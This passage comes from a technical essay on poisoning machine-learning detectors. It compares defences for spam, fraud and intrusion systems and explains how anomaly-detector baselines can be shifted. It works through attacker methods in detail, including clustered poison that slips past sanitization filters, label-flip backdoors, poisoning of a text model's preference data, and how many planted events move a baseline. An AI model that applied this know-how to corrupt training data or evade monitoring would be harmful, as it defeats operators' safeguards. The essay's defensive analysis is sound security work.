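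The gaps are also the cheapest places to poison, for the same reason that rare words were in SpamBayes.

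## Protecting a classifier's training data

Poisoning is a reason to drop classifiers trained on labelled data only if operators can't protect that data well enough. Operators can limit what reporters contribute, test each new model, filter the training data, or let many separately trained models vote. These measures stop much of the crude, large-scale poisoning but do worse against attackers who target a few cases or know how the defence works.

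### Checks on reporters and new models

Bursztein advises providers to make sure no small group of users or internet addresses supplies a large share of the training data. Besides capping each user's examples, a provider can give less weight to each further report from the same user. Suppose a user's first report counts as 1, the next as a half, the next as a quarter and so on. One account's reports then always total less than 2, so the spammer who needed 25 false "not spam" reports to unblock loan offers would need at least 13 accounts. That might stop an amateur, but Microsoft accused Boris Mizhen's group of opening millions of accounts.

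Limits on reporters also don't stop attackers who don't file reports. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends ordinary spam, and can send it from any number of addresses. A fraudster with thirty victims adds only a few payments from each account.

A provider can also compare each new model with the one it would replace. In a dark launch, the new model scores live traffic but doesn't act on it. Alternatively, Bursztein suggests letting it handle a fraction of the traffic or replaying past traffic. The dictionary attack would be obvious in any of these tests, because the new filter would reject about a third of legitimate mail. Unblocked loan offers would be much harder to spot. If they make up 400 of a million messages, they change only 0.04% of decisions, and retraining on clean data may well change more than that. The provider would have to sort the changed decisions by sender or topic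 to notice that 400 of them concern the same kind of message.

A patient attacker can avoid setting off the alarm, because each new model is compared only with the one before it. If the alarm goes off when 1% of decisions change, an attacker who changes half a percent at every retraining could change 10% in 20 rounds. Comparing the new model with a much older one would reveal the shift, but it would also pick up ordinary concept drift.

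A curated test set, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, stays the same when the model is retrained. It contains known attacks and normal content, and the provider launches a new model only if it classifies them accurately. A slow attack will eventually make the model fail this test if it affects the kinds of messages in the set, but a narrow attack may go undetected. A set of 10,000 messages with the same mix as the traffic above would contain about four loan offers, and misclassifying all four would lower accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Kaspersky's delayed backdoor would also go undetected. Curated sets become outdated too, and a provider that updates its set from unchecked user reports gives attackers a way to poison the test set.

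Bursztein doesn't report how much poison these controls stopped at Google.

### Testing what each message does to the filter

Nelson and colleagues devised a more direct test against their own attacks, called Reject On Negative Impact. The operator trains the filter with and without a candidate message and drops the message if it makes the filter clearly worse. A single message barely affects a filter trained on 10,000, so they magnified its effect by using tiny training sets:

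1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation at random from the existing data.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws and average the results.

Nelson and colleagues ran 105 tests with dictionary messages of seven types and 120 with ordinary spam. Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers rejected all the attack messages and no ordinary spam, although Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

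The test failed against the focused attack, which targets one email that the victim has not yet received. The validation messages come from old mail, so they may show no damage. A backdoor would probably pass too, because no validation message contains the trigger. The test also judges messages one at a time, so it can miss a group of messages that are harmful only in combination.

Testing messages this way also takes a lot of computation. Each candidate needs five extra rounds of training, so a provider with a million new messages a day would have to train five million small filters daily. Each filter trains quickly in SpamBayes, which only counts words, but with slower learning methods the total training time soon becomes prohibitive. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) judged such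 retraining impractical for many applications.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds each time they trained it. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so higher thresholds might still separate them. They trained a filter on half of the data and used its scores on the other half to choose the thresholds. Legitimate mail no longer landed in the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the data.

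### Removing or relabelling suspicious examples

Data sanitization means removing or relabelling suspicious examples before training. Paudice and colleagues compared several ways to remove outliers, all of which start from a small set of trusted examples that the operator has checked. One measures the distance from each new example to the fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label. It drops the new example if that distance is greater than the same measurement for 99% of the trusted examples.

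They tested this on Spambase, a public collection of about 4,000 emails, using 200 emails for training and another 200 as the trusted set. The attacker searched for the most damaging examples, much as Biggio and colleagues had done. Poison equal to 20% of the training data raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5% without the filter and to 11.4% with it. On pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s, the same proportion of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filters held it to between 7% and 16%.

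The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the learning method but did not take the filter into account, so the poisoned examples were far from genuine ones. Plain label flipping was harder to filter out because the mislabelled emails were real. With 20% of labels flipped on Spambase, the filter reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%, so more than half of the damage remained.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, therefore tried relabelling. Their method gives each training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the training data, if a large enough share of them carry it. In tests with 100 training examples, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error on Spambase by 4.5, while relabelling kept it close to its level without an attack. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier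 slightly worse because it changed some correct labels. The researchers used another 100 trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours.

This defence should work well against the false reports on loan offers. After 25 false reports, about nine in ten neighbours of a typical loan offer are still labelled spam, so the method would correct the false labels. It would also relabel the 20 legitimate offers in the data as spam. To defeat the method, the attacker would need more than half of the loan offers to be labelled legitimate, which would take about 380 false reports instead of 25. Beyond that point, the method would help the attacker by relabelling the 400 correctly labelled spam messages as legitimate.

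### Poison that passes as normal

Paudice and colleagues left open what happens when poisoned examples work together, and the answer is bad for sanitization. On a set of spam and legitimate mail that includes the Enron archive, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to about 24%. The defender had first discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attack worked against each of five common filters:

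- The nearest-neighbour filter drops examples that lie far from their five closest neighbours. If the attacker puts six copies of an example in one place, each copy has five neighbours at a distance of zero, which makes it look more ordinary than most genuine emails.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and drops the examples that it fits badly. A model gains more by fitting a whole cluster than a lone oddity, so it tends to fit the cluster.
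- Another filter finds the main patterns in the data and drops whatever doesn't follow them, but a large enough cluster can itself become one of the main patterns.
- The other two filters measure how far an example lies from the average of its class, one in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class averages. Poison making up 3% of the data hardly moves an average, so the attacker can work out the cut-off in advance and put the poison just inside it.

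An attacker can cluster poisoned examples without weakening the attack. For support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, copies of just two examples, one per class, can match the effect of any poisoned set, as long as the region that the filter accepts for each class has no gaps or dents. Deleting exact duplicates may not stop this, because an attacker could vary the copies slightly, as Yang and colleagues did with malware. Deleting near-copies could also remove ordinary newsletters, which arrive as thousands of nearly identical messages.

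The attacker had unusual advantages. He knew the training data, the training procedure and the test emails, and he chose the labels. When he didn't know the test emails, the strongest version of the attack still pushed the error to 19%. The loss filter limited the damage much better when the defender trained the classifier differently from how the attacker expected.

All five filters are anomaly detectors applied to training data, and the attacker beat them by making the poison look normal or by changing what counted as normal. An operator who abandons labelled classifiers for anomaly detection because sanitization fails would be relying on the same technique. Real attacks may be harder to disguise than poison, because poison only has to be in the training data, while a phishing message also has to persuade someone to hand over a password.

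A filter built only on trusted data, like the one Paudice and colleagues used to remove outliers, would resist clustered poison because it measures distances to examples the attacker doesn't control. Poison placed just inside its cut-off would still get through. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against correctly labelled or stealthy poison that looks statistically normal.

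### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense with a guarantee that holds even when the poisoned examples look normal. The method splits the training data into k parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on its own content, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote on each new case. An added message goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

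Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 that a message is spam. After 29 switched votes the result is 51 to 50, and it takes a thirtieth to reverse it. So no 29 added messages, whatever they contain, can change the verdict. Apart from a rule for ties, the general formula is

guarantee = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

Changing an existing message counts as removing one and adding another, so the same vote protects against only 14 altered messages.

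The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 101 messages, far more than 29. Scattered at random, they would reach about 64 of the 101 parts. Even a unanimous vote of 101 models is guaranteed to withstand at most 50 added messages. The operator would need more than 200 models in complete agreement, and with 10,000 training messages each model would learn from about 50.

A poisoned model doesn't always change its vote, so the real result may be better than the guarantee. Here it might not be, because each affected part would have about 99 ordinary messages and at least one dictionary message, roughly the same 1% share that made the whole filter useless.

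Levine and Feizi measured how the splitting affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They also tested a variant that protects only against false labels. All its models share features learned from the whole set of pictures without labels, and each model uses the labels from its own part. The guarantees in the table are medians, so at least half of the test pictures keep their correct class against that many changes.

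| Parts | Added or removed pictures tolerated | Accuracy | False labels tolerated (variant) | Accuracy (variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 25 | 90.9% |
| 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 124 | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 392 | 89.0% |

More parts allow a larger guarantee in principle, but the models become so poor that they stop agreeing. The variant avoids most of this loss. It would suit a provider worried about false votes on other people's newsletters, but it wouldn't cover a spammer who votes for his own mail, because it assumes the attacker can't add examples.

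*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists the practical drawbacks of such voting. The operator may have to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for each decision, and collect thousands of times more data than one classifier needs. The data requirement is harder to meet when attacks are rare. If a bank splits 1,000 confirmed frauds among 101 models, each model gets about ten.

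Researchers have since improved the guarantees, but with limited benefit for spam and fraud detection. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two classes with the most votes and reports gains of about 12% to 27% over the previous best. With only two classes, such as spam and legitimate, the second round repeats the first.

The standard guarantee also assumes that a single bad example is enough to switch a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. If nine models vote 7 to 2, the attacker has to switch three votes, so the standard guarantee covers two false labels. If each model needs at least 20 false labels to switch, the guarantee rises to 59. On CIFAR-10,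 the median number of false labels tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with this method and the training data split into ten parts than with the standard guarantee and 1,000 parts. The main results cover only false labels, and they apply to idealised neural networks with infinitely wide layers.

Networks of accounts are harder to split, because cutting the links between accounts destroys much of the information. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), when the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data could usefully be split into only about ten parts. Ten models can guarantee that a prediction stays the same under at most five changes to the training data.

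Voting can make poisoning less effective even when it can't guarantee protection. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that corrupted 10% of the examples used to teach a small text-generating model which answers people prefer. If the examples were split into 20 parts, that much poison would reach all of them, so voting guaranteed no protection. Yet a vote among 20 models, one trained on each part, cut the attack's success rate from between 9% and 47%, depending on the target and settings, to 3% or less. The attack was not designed to get around voting, and the result may not carry over to filters, which make yes-or-no decisions instead of generating text.

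### Cleaning from trusted models or verified examples

Several defences from 2026 check training data against something the attacker hasn't touched. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, screened files before they entered a malware detector's training set. They trained three models on separate trusted data, each looking at a different aspect of a file, and admitted a new file only if all three agreed. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and let in 84.5% of clean files. A person would have to check the other 15.5%, or the detector would have to train without them.

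The attack did less damage than the drop in detection suggests. When mislabelled, lightly altered malware made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. But the false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector ranked files by risk almost as well as before. The poisoning had mostly made the detector flag fewer files, so lowering its threshold should recover much of the lost detection. When the same files were correctly labelled, performance stayed stable. Dolejš and colleagues tested only a single round of poisoning, so their results don't show whether the checkpoint would stop a slow attack.

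Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show why the outside reference matters. Their attacker flips 3% of the labels on CIFAR-10 to plant a backdoor, without changing the pictures. Dey and Islam then apply a nearest-neighbour check like the one used for relabelling, which gives each picture a suspicion score based on whether its neighbours carry other labels. They measure how often a mislabelled picture scores higher than a correctly labelled one, where 50% is chance. For labels attacked to make the model mistake dogs for cats, the result was 55% with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels and 97% with features from a public image model not trained on those labels. The poisoned model had learned to treat the mislabelled pictures as similar to their false class, which hid them from the check.

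Finding more bad labels didn't always make the final model safer. On the dog and cat labels, a check with a better detection score left the attack 2.6 times as successful as another check did. The check that gave the best protection was also the first to fail against an attacker who knew about it. For spam, a general language model that has never seen the provider's user reports might serve as the outside reference, but Dey and Islam tested only pictures.

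In October 2026, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, took a different starting point, a handful of examples that an expert has inspected. On CIFAR-10 they used 22 pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that the expert had confirmed as poisoned. A neural network trained on a different set of pictures measures how similar each remaining training example is to those 22. The estimated chance that an example is poisoned is

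p = Σ w_j g_j / Σ w_j, where w_j = exp(τ · similarity to verified example j)

Here g_j is 1 for a poisoned verified example and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. The method removes every example whose p is at least 0.5.

In each test, the researchers planted 500 poisoned but correctly labelled pictures among 50,000 to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The method found at least 480 on average and cut the attacks' success rates from 15–100% to 5% or less. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training data, and a third to a half of the removed pictures were clean. It was less effective against backdoors, where 13% to 46% of triggered pictures still fooled the model, compared with about 90% or more without a defence. On a larger set of pictures, it found only about half of the poison, though the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

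Han and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the method, for example by making the poisoned examples less alike. They also assume that the expert's verdicts are right, which is a demanding assumption for subtle poison. In an experiment they cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of correctly labelled poisoned pictures. False user reports should be easier to catch, because anyone who opens an advertisement marked "not spam" can see that the label is wrong.

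## The argument for detecting deviations from normal behaviour

An anomaly detector has no labelled attacks to protect, so it might not need most of these defences. Markus Jakobsson, a phishing researcher who was then chief scientist of the email security company Agari, argued briefly for such detectors in October 2017. "While bad changes on a daily basis, good does not," he wrote in SecurityWeek's *The Challenge of Training AI to Detect Unique Threats*, so it is better to model what is good and look for deviations. He was worried about attacks that change faster than anyone can collect examples of them, not about poisoning.

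With poisoning included, the argument has four premises:

1. Without labels, attackers lose the user reports, votes and shared feeds through which they plant false ones.
2. Normal behaviour is plentiful and changes slowly, so it matters less that examples of attacks are scarce and soon out of date.
3. Each baseline describes one person or firm, so an attacker has to get into that particular record to corrupt it.
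4. Attacks deviate from normal behaviour, including attacks of a kind nobody has seen before.

### Nearly four years of email without labelled attacks

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) built a detector for the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with thousands of employees. It looks for spearphishing (phishing aimed at particular people) that lures staff to a fake login page. The lab knew of fewer than ten such attacks among the roughly 370 million emails in the data, which ran from March 2013 to January 2017. That was far too few to train a classifier.

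Flagging every unusual sender would not have worked either. About 40% of sender names appeared in only one email. Even among names with more than 100 emails, 52% appeared with more than one address, because people also write from personal accounts and many people share a name. Flagging every new address under a familiar name would have produced 1.3 million alerts.

The detector therefore considers only emails with a link that somebody clicked, and describes each click with four numbers. Two concern the website: how many times people at the lab had visited it before, and how many days passed between the first visit and the email's arrival. The other two concern the sender and depend on the type of impersonation. To catch an attacker using a colleague's name, the detector counts the days on which that name and address had appeared together, and the weeks in which mail had come from that name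 every weekday, because people trust a name they see daily. Separate versions cover senders with an unfamiliar name and address, and employees' accounts that an attacker has hijacked.

For each number, the researchers decided in advance which direction is suspicious. The score of a click E is then

score(E) = number of other clicks X such that E is at least as suspicious as X on all four numbers

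Four invented clicks show how this works. Lower values are more suspicious in the first three columns of numbers, and higher values are more suspicious in the fourth.

| Click | Earlier visits to the site | Days since first visit | Days name and address seen together | Weeks of daily mail from the name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor using a colleague's name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 3 |
| Colleague's link to a new conference site | 0 | 0 | 300 | 50 | 1 |
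| Newsletter from a stranger | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colleague's link to a popular site | 5,000 | 900 | 400 | 40 | 0 |

The newsletter comes from a nearly unknown sender and links to a nearly unknown site, but it scores zero because nobody has a reason to trust the name.

Each night the system ranks the past month's clicks and keeps as many of the highest-scoring ones as the security team would accept as alerts in 30 days. A new click raises an alert if it is at least as suspicious, on all four numbers, as at least one click in that set. The team set a limit of ten alerts a day, two of them for hijacked accounts.

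Over a test period of 1,232 days, the detector found 17 of 19 known campaigns. On 100 randomly chosen days, it raised a median of seven alerts a day. It caught six of the seven successful attacks in the lab's incident records and two successful attacks that the lab had not known about. The full budget of ten alerts a day would mean about 725 alerts for every campaign found. That was workable only because analysts could dismiss 98% of alerts in about two seconds each by looking at the subject line, sender and link.

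The detection rate of 17 out of 19 campaigns is probably an overestimate. Twelve of the 19 were not in the incident records. Staff found them by checking 15,521 alerts from an older version of the detector and a batch version of the same scoring rule, so the count excludes any campaign that neither version flagged and nobody reported. The detector caught six of the seven campaigns that were in the incident records. This result is more independent, but the sample is small.

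Ho and colleagues also ran three standard anomaly detectors on the same numbers. With ten alerts a day, these found three or four of the 19 campaigns, and the best of them would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17. They flagged anything rare, including logins by employees who lived far away. The lab's detector flagged only clicks that were rare in ways that would help a phisher. The researchers specified those ways themselves rather than learning them from the record of normal mail.

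### What attackers lose when there are no labels

Darktrace, which sells anomaly detection software, dismisses supervised learning as "signatures on steroids" in *The best signature move*. It advertises a system that learns how each employee and device normally behaves, without examples of attacks. Darktrace has a commercial interest in claiming that this catches new attacks, but learning without labels also blocks some kinds of poisoning. A competitor's false spam reports against a newsletter have no effect if the system does not train on reports. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes would backfire, because an anomaly detector trained on the attack messages would treat their words as normal and let more mail through.

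Most spammers and fraudsters, however, want the detector to let more through, and they don't need labels to achieve that, because unlabelled training data is in effect all labelled normal. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 against employees who misuse their access and outsiders who use an employee's account. It learns from a year of records of who opened which document, database table or internal website, and every access in the training set is labelled "benign".

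The detector then needs examples of the opposite class, so the training program creates them by pairing one employee's access with another employee's role and colleagues. If Alice in payroll opened a salary table and Bob in hardware opened a chip design, the invented examples are Alice opening the chip design and Bob opening the salary table. A neural network learns to tell the real pairs from the invented ones, and gives a high score to any new access that resembles the invented ones. Outsiders cannot vote on the labels in this process. But a spy's access that went unnoticed is labelled "benign" in the training set, just as an undisputed fraud is in a bank's.

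*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes unnoticed contamination as common, with the assumption of clean training data "routinely violated" through faults or deliberate poisoning. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) says that an operator can't reliably repair a detector trained on contaminated data by training it further, since nobody can guarantee clean data for this.

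Labels also tend to come back once the detector is in use, because somebody has to decide which alerts are real. SecurityWeek reports that Gunter Ollmann, an executive at the security company Vectra Networks, described a system that learns a network's usual behaviour by itself. Staff can help it with manually labelled events, and an analyst still has to evaluate what it finds. An abstract on Google Research's page for Sadegh Momeni describes security staff acting as "teachers" whose answers improved a model's precision over time. Even raising the threshold after a run of false alarms is a way of learning from labels. An attacker could exploit this by causing harmless oddities until staff stop looking at that sort of alert.

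These labels are much harder to corrupt than a public report button, though, because spammers can open mail accounts in bulk but not analyst accounts. Operators can also keep the labels out of training. At the Berkeley lab, staff used their verdicts on the 15,521 alerts to test the detector, and the number of daily alerts depended on their workload. An operator who gives up labels therefore closes the public channels for false ones, but gains no protection against attacks that nobody noticed. Only experiments can show how many of those attacks a baseline can contain before it stops working.

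### How much normal behaviour changes

Normal behaviour is plentiful. Google's detector learns from about ten billion accesses a year, whereas the Berkeley lab had fewer than ten attacks in almost four years. Jakobsson's claim that good doesn't change is more doubtful, but he had put it more carefully in an earlier column, SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Protection*, where he wrote that good "does not change in an adversarial manner". People change jobs, phones and suppliers, but they don't do it to defeat a detector. That is a reason to expect normal behaviour to be easier to follow than attacks, even though it still changes.

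Companies that sell anomaly detection acknowledge its drawbacks. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural email security, puts the usual training period at several weeks to 90 days in *Anomaly-Based Detection and the Shift Toward Behavioral Security* (2026). It warns that seasonal business cycles affect the baseline and that new employees, new applications and reorganisations require constant upkeep. Darktrace says its system learns a business in about a week and may produce some noise at first.

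Ho and colleagues' detector found the same attacks and raised as many alerts with three months of past mail as with six. With only one month, it missed one of those attacks, and its median number of alerts rose from 7 a day to 18 because too many senders and websites looked new.

An attacker can also use the early period. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of activity on Amazon's cloud and can demand extra proof of identity. In the first week of a new baseline, the system can't reliably tell a careful imitator from a genuine new user with slightly odd habits. The proposed remedy is to be stricter with newcomers, which would presumably also mean more checks on honest ones. Banks face a worse version of this problem when a stranger applies for an account, because there may be no earlier behaviour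 to compare with.

One way round this is to learn from groups instead of individuals. Kantchelian and colleagues tested a model whose training data ended a year before a simulated attack. Despite the reorganisations and job changes in between, it did about as well as a newly trained model at the very low false positive rates where they use it. The old model still received current data, however. Google updates each employee's team, meetings and code reviews daily, and the list of people who have opened a document grows with each access. The relation between people's work and the things they open stayed stable for the year. A new engineer can get sensible scores from the start because the engineer's colleagues already have a record.

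Kantchelian and colleagues expect that a classifier trained on Google's known past incidents would do worse than their method, because the next attack will involve different people, targets and aims. This is an assumption they did not test.

### Who can add to the record

Darktrace says in *Breaking down ICES* that it builds a profile of every employee, while other vendors typically train on data from all their customers. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) reviews similar research systems that record each sender's usual words, formatting, sending times and recipients, then check whether the real sender wrote a new message. Separate profiles give an attacker more work, because corrupting one accountant's profile affects only the mail checked against it, whereas a false label in a shared feed can reach every detector that learns from it.

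How well this protects a baseline depends on who can add to it. Only somebody with the card or its details can add a payment to a cardholder's history, but anyone can add to a company's email history by sending it a message. Ho and colleagues point out that an attacker could send mail under someone else's name for several days before the real attack, so that the name and the false address already have a history together. Each extra message increases the risk that a colleague notices the impostor.

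Attackers who hijack an account start with its established record. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) describes vendor email compromise, in which criminals send fraudulent invoices from a supplier's real account, so the name, address and long business relationship all match the baseline. The simulated fraudster of Paladini and colleagues started from a similar position in online banking.

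A hijacker rarely matches all of the account owner's normal behaviour, though. When an employee at the Berkeley lab sends mail after logging in from a new internet address, the detector looks up how often that employee, and how many others, have logged in from the same city. In the test, it caught both of the campaigns that used hijacked accounts. But this check depends on the lab having its own staff's login records. It has none for a supplier, and Ho and colleagues say that they might miss attacks from an employee's compromised personal account. A firm that receives a false invoice from a supplier's hijacked account has to rely on other signs, such as a new bank account number or an unusual request.

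There is also a trade-off between using a lot of data and using data about one person. In the earlier example, a missed fraud raised one customer's average transfer by a quarter, but it would have almost no effect on a model of a million customers' payments. A personal baseline is hard to alter without access to the account, but an intruder who has access can shift it easily. How far they could shift it without setting off an alarm depends on the detector and how often it updates, so it has to be measured for each system.

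### Whether attacks stand out

Abnormal AI tells customers that new attacks create behavioural anomalies even when no signature for them exists. Bursztein makes the same point from experience at Google and recommends anomaly detection as a first line of defence against previously unseen attacks. His main example is cryptocurrency mining on Google's cloud computers, which the company had not foreseen. Google already monitored how each rented machine used its resources over time, and that pattern changes drastically when a machine starts mining. Google used this change to curb the abuse and to warn customers whose machines criminals had taken over.

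Bursztein doesn't report what share of mining Google caught or how many false alarms there were. Mining is also an easy case because it makes money by computing, so a hijacked machine can't look idle and still make a worthwhile profit. Bank fraud has a similar weak point, since the thief has to change the recipient's account. For an attack to stand out, the detector has to monitor behaviour that the attack requires.

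Some attackers can do everything they need without deviating from their normal behaviour. Kantchelian and colleagues name this as their detector's main limitation: it can't catch an employee who steals files from his own project, because opening those files is his job. Attackers who do deviate may also escape detection. Fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal area of work. If analysts had audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen. That is a good result for auditing so few people in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but most of the volunteers would have gone undetected.

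Several experiments from 2026 test attacks that deliberately imitate normal behaviour. The system for Amazon's cloud detected 91.0% of simulated attacks overall but 83.9% of those that mimicked a user's behaviour. Its designers estimate that planned changes would reduce the miss rate for these attacks from 16% to less than 8%. They based this on the 45 attacks the system had missed, so the estimate needs testing on new attacks.

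Other detectors map which programs on a computer start other programs or open files, and search the map for unusual patterns. An attacker can try to hide by adding harmless steps around the malicious ones. According to *ProvAgent* (2026), several earlier detectors are highly vulnerable to this padding. The paper's own detector learns what each identity on the system normally does. Its performance stayed stable because padding that didn't fit an identity's normal behaviour made the attack more conspicuous. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found padding largely ineffective against detectors that judge individual programs and actions instead of the overall pattern.

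This is partly a matter of arithmetic. In the earlier card example, a €55 payment had an anomaly score of 1 and a €400 payment had a score of 24. If a thief hides one €400 payment among 99 payments of €55, the average score is only 1.23, but the highest is still 24. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wanted a score for each employee that harmless activity could not lower, although they concede that their clustering method doesn't guarantee this.

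The padding tests may make these newer detectors look safer than they are, since both papers reused an attack designed for other kinds of detector. *IDSMorph* (2026) tested two kinds of imitation on a detector of malicious network traffic. Copying the form of normal traffic reduced detection performance by less than 2 points, and copying both that and the way users move between services reduced it by less than 3. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for every imitation, and notes that an attacker who copied all the observed service accesses could remove the evidence altogether. Such an attacker might not be able to do much, but a spy who only wanted to read what the user reads could still succeed.

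Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a more basic objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a critique of machine learning for detecting network intrusions. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble what it has seen before than at finding what is new. They gave the example of Amazon's recommendations, which work because they look for products that people often buy together. A system that looked for products people don't buy together would have no clear answer, because many pairs of products have no buyers in common. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but a detector of novel attacks has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as an attack. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks. They also stressed that unusual activity often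 isn't harmful, so an operator has to work out what each oddity means.

Paxson later worked on the Berkeley detector with Ho, and its design fits the critique. The two attacks it found that the lab hadn't known about were of a familiar kind, emails with a link to a fake login page. It would miss a message that persuades the finance department to make a bank transfer, because there is no link to click. Jakobsson's proposal in SecurityWeek also relies on knowing the attack. It uses machine learning to classify senders as trusted or not and to check whether a displayed name resembles a trusted sender's, but a hand-written rule marks a stranger with a trusted-looking name as dangerous. Google's insider detector makes up for the missing class by training on invented examples of it, which works as long as real attackers open things that don't fit their role. Of these cases, the cloud mining comes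 closest to an attack that nobody had described to the detector in advance.

Attackers can't poison knowledge that people build into a detector by hand, as they can learned labels, but that knowledge limits the detector to the kinds of attack its designers thought of. The premise that attacks deviate from normal behaviour therefore needs measuring more than any other. Almost every attack differs from normal behaviour in some respect, but so do more than a million harmless emails at a single laboratory. A detector should be judged by how many attacks it finds within the number of alerts that people can check, and by whether a classifier trained on labelled examples would have found more.

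## Poisoning the model of normal behaviour

Operators keep a baseline current by adding new events to the record of normal activity, usually leaving out those that raised an alarm. An attacker can exploit this by creating events that are slightly unusual but raise no alarm. Each one is recorded as normal and moves the baseline a little towards the planned attack, until the attack itself raises no alarm.

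### How far each accepted event moves the baseline

The simplest baseline is a single point, the average of the features of past events. The detector accepts a new event if it lies within a fixed distance r of this centre. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker who knows the detector and its data exactly can move the centre. The attacker moves it furthest by placing each event on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack.

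If the centre is the average of m events, one more event at distance r moves it by r/(m + 1). Starting from n genuine events, the attacker adds i of his own, and the total shift D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of events he needs:

i ≈ n(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 genuine events, an attacker needs to plant about 6,389 events to shift the centre by two radii, and about 19,086 to shift it by three. A shift of two radii lets through an attack that originally lay three radii from the centre.

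The number of planted events needed rises so steeply because each event makes a detector that keeps all past data harder to move. Such a detector also adapts poorly when people's real habits change, so most operators want a baseline that gradually discounts old events, for instance by giving each new event a fixed weight of 1/n. Every planted event then moves the centre by r/n, so the shift after i events is D = i/n, and moving the centre two radii takes only 2,000 events. Kloft and Laskov published both results in 2010, and Nelson and Joseph had found the exponential growth for unlimited memory in 2006.

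A window that keeps the latest 1,000 events and drops the oldest is weaker still if the attacker supplies all the new ones. The first events dropped are genuine ones near the old centre, so losing them also moves the average towards the attack. By the same arithmetic, about 1,160 planted events are enough. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that drops whichever stored event most resembles the new one, which should keep the record varied. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of planted events, and with many features it grew faster than under the fixed-weight rule.

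All of this assumes that r stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov warn that attackers could also poison the radius if the detector learned it. In the earlier card example, the cardholder's payments average €40 with a standard deviation of €15. Suppose the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average, so the limit is €85. If it has 100 past payments, forgets nothing and never updates the standard deviation, a thief would need nearly 110,000 payments to make one of €400 pass. If it also recalculates the standard deviation, payments just under the limit raise the limit much faster, and 64 are enough. The thief would have stolen about €13,000 through those 64 payments, far more than the final €400.

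### When genuine events pull the baseline back

In practice genuine events keep arriving while the attacker plants his own. Suppose a share ν of the new events is his, and the centre has already moved by D radii. Each of his events pushes it outwards by r/n. Each genuine event, which on average lies at the original centre, pulls it back by Dr/n. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the centre never moves further than

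D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the events can shift the centre by up to about 0.05 radii. With half of the events, the attacker can shift it by one radius, and with two thirds, by two. An attack that needs a larger shift than the attacker's share of events allows will fail, however long it continues.

The formula assumes that the detector accepts every genuine event. Once the centre has moved, some genuine events fall outside the radius, the detector rejects them, and they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on the false positive rate. If the detector starts flagging more than a share α of legitimate events, the operator stops the learning and restores a safe earlier baseline. The limit becomes

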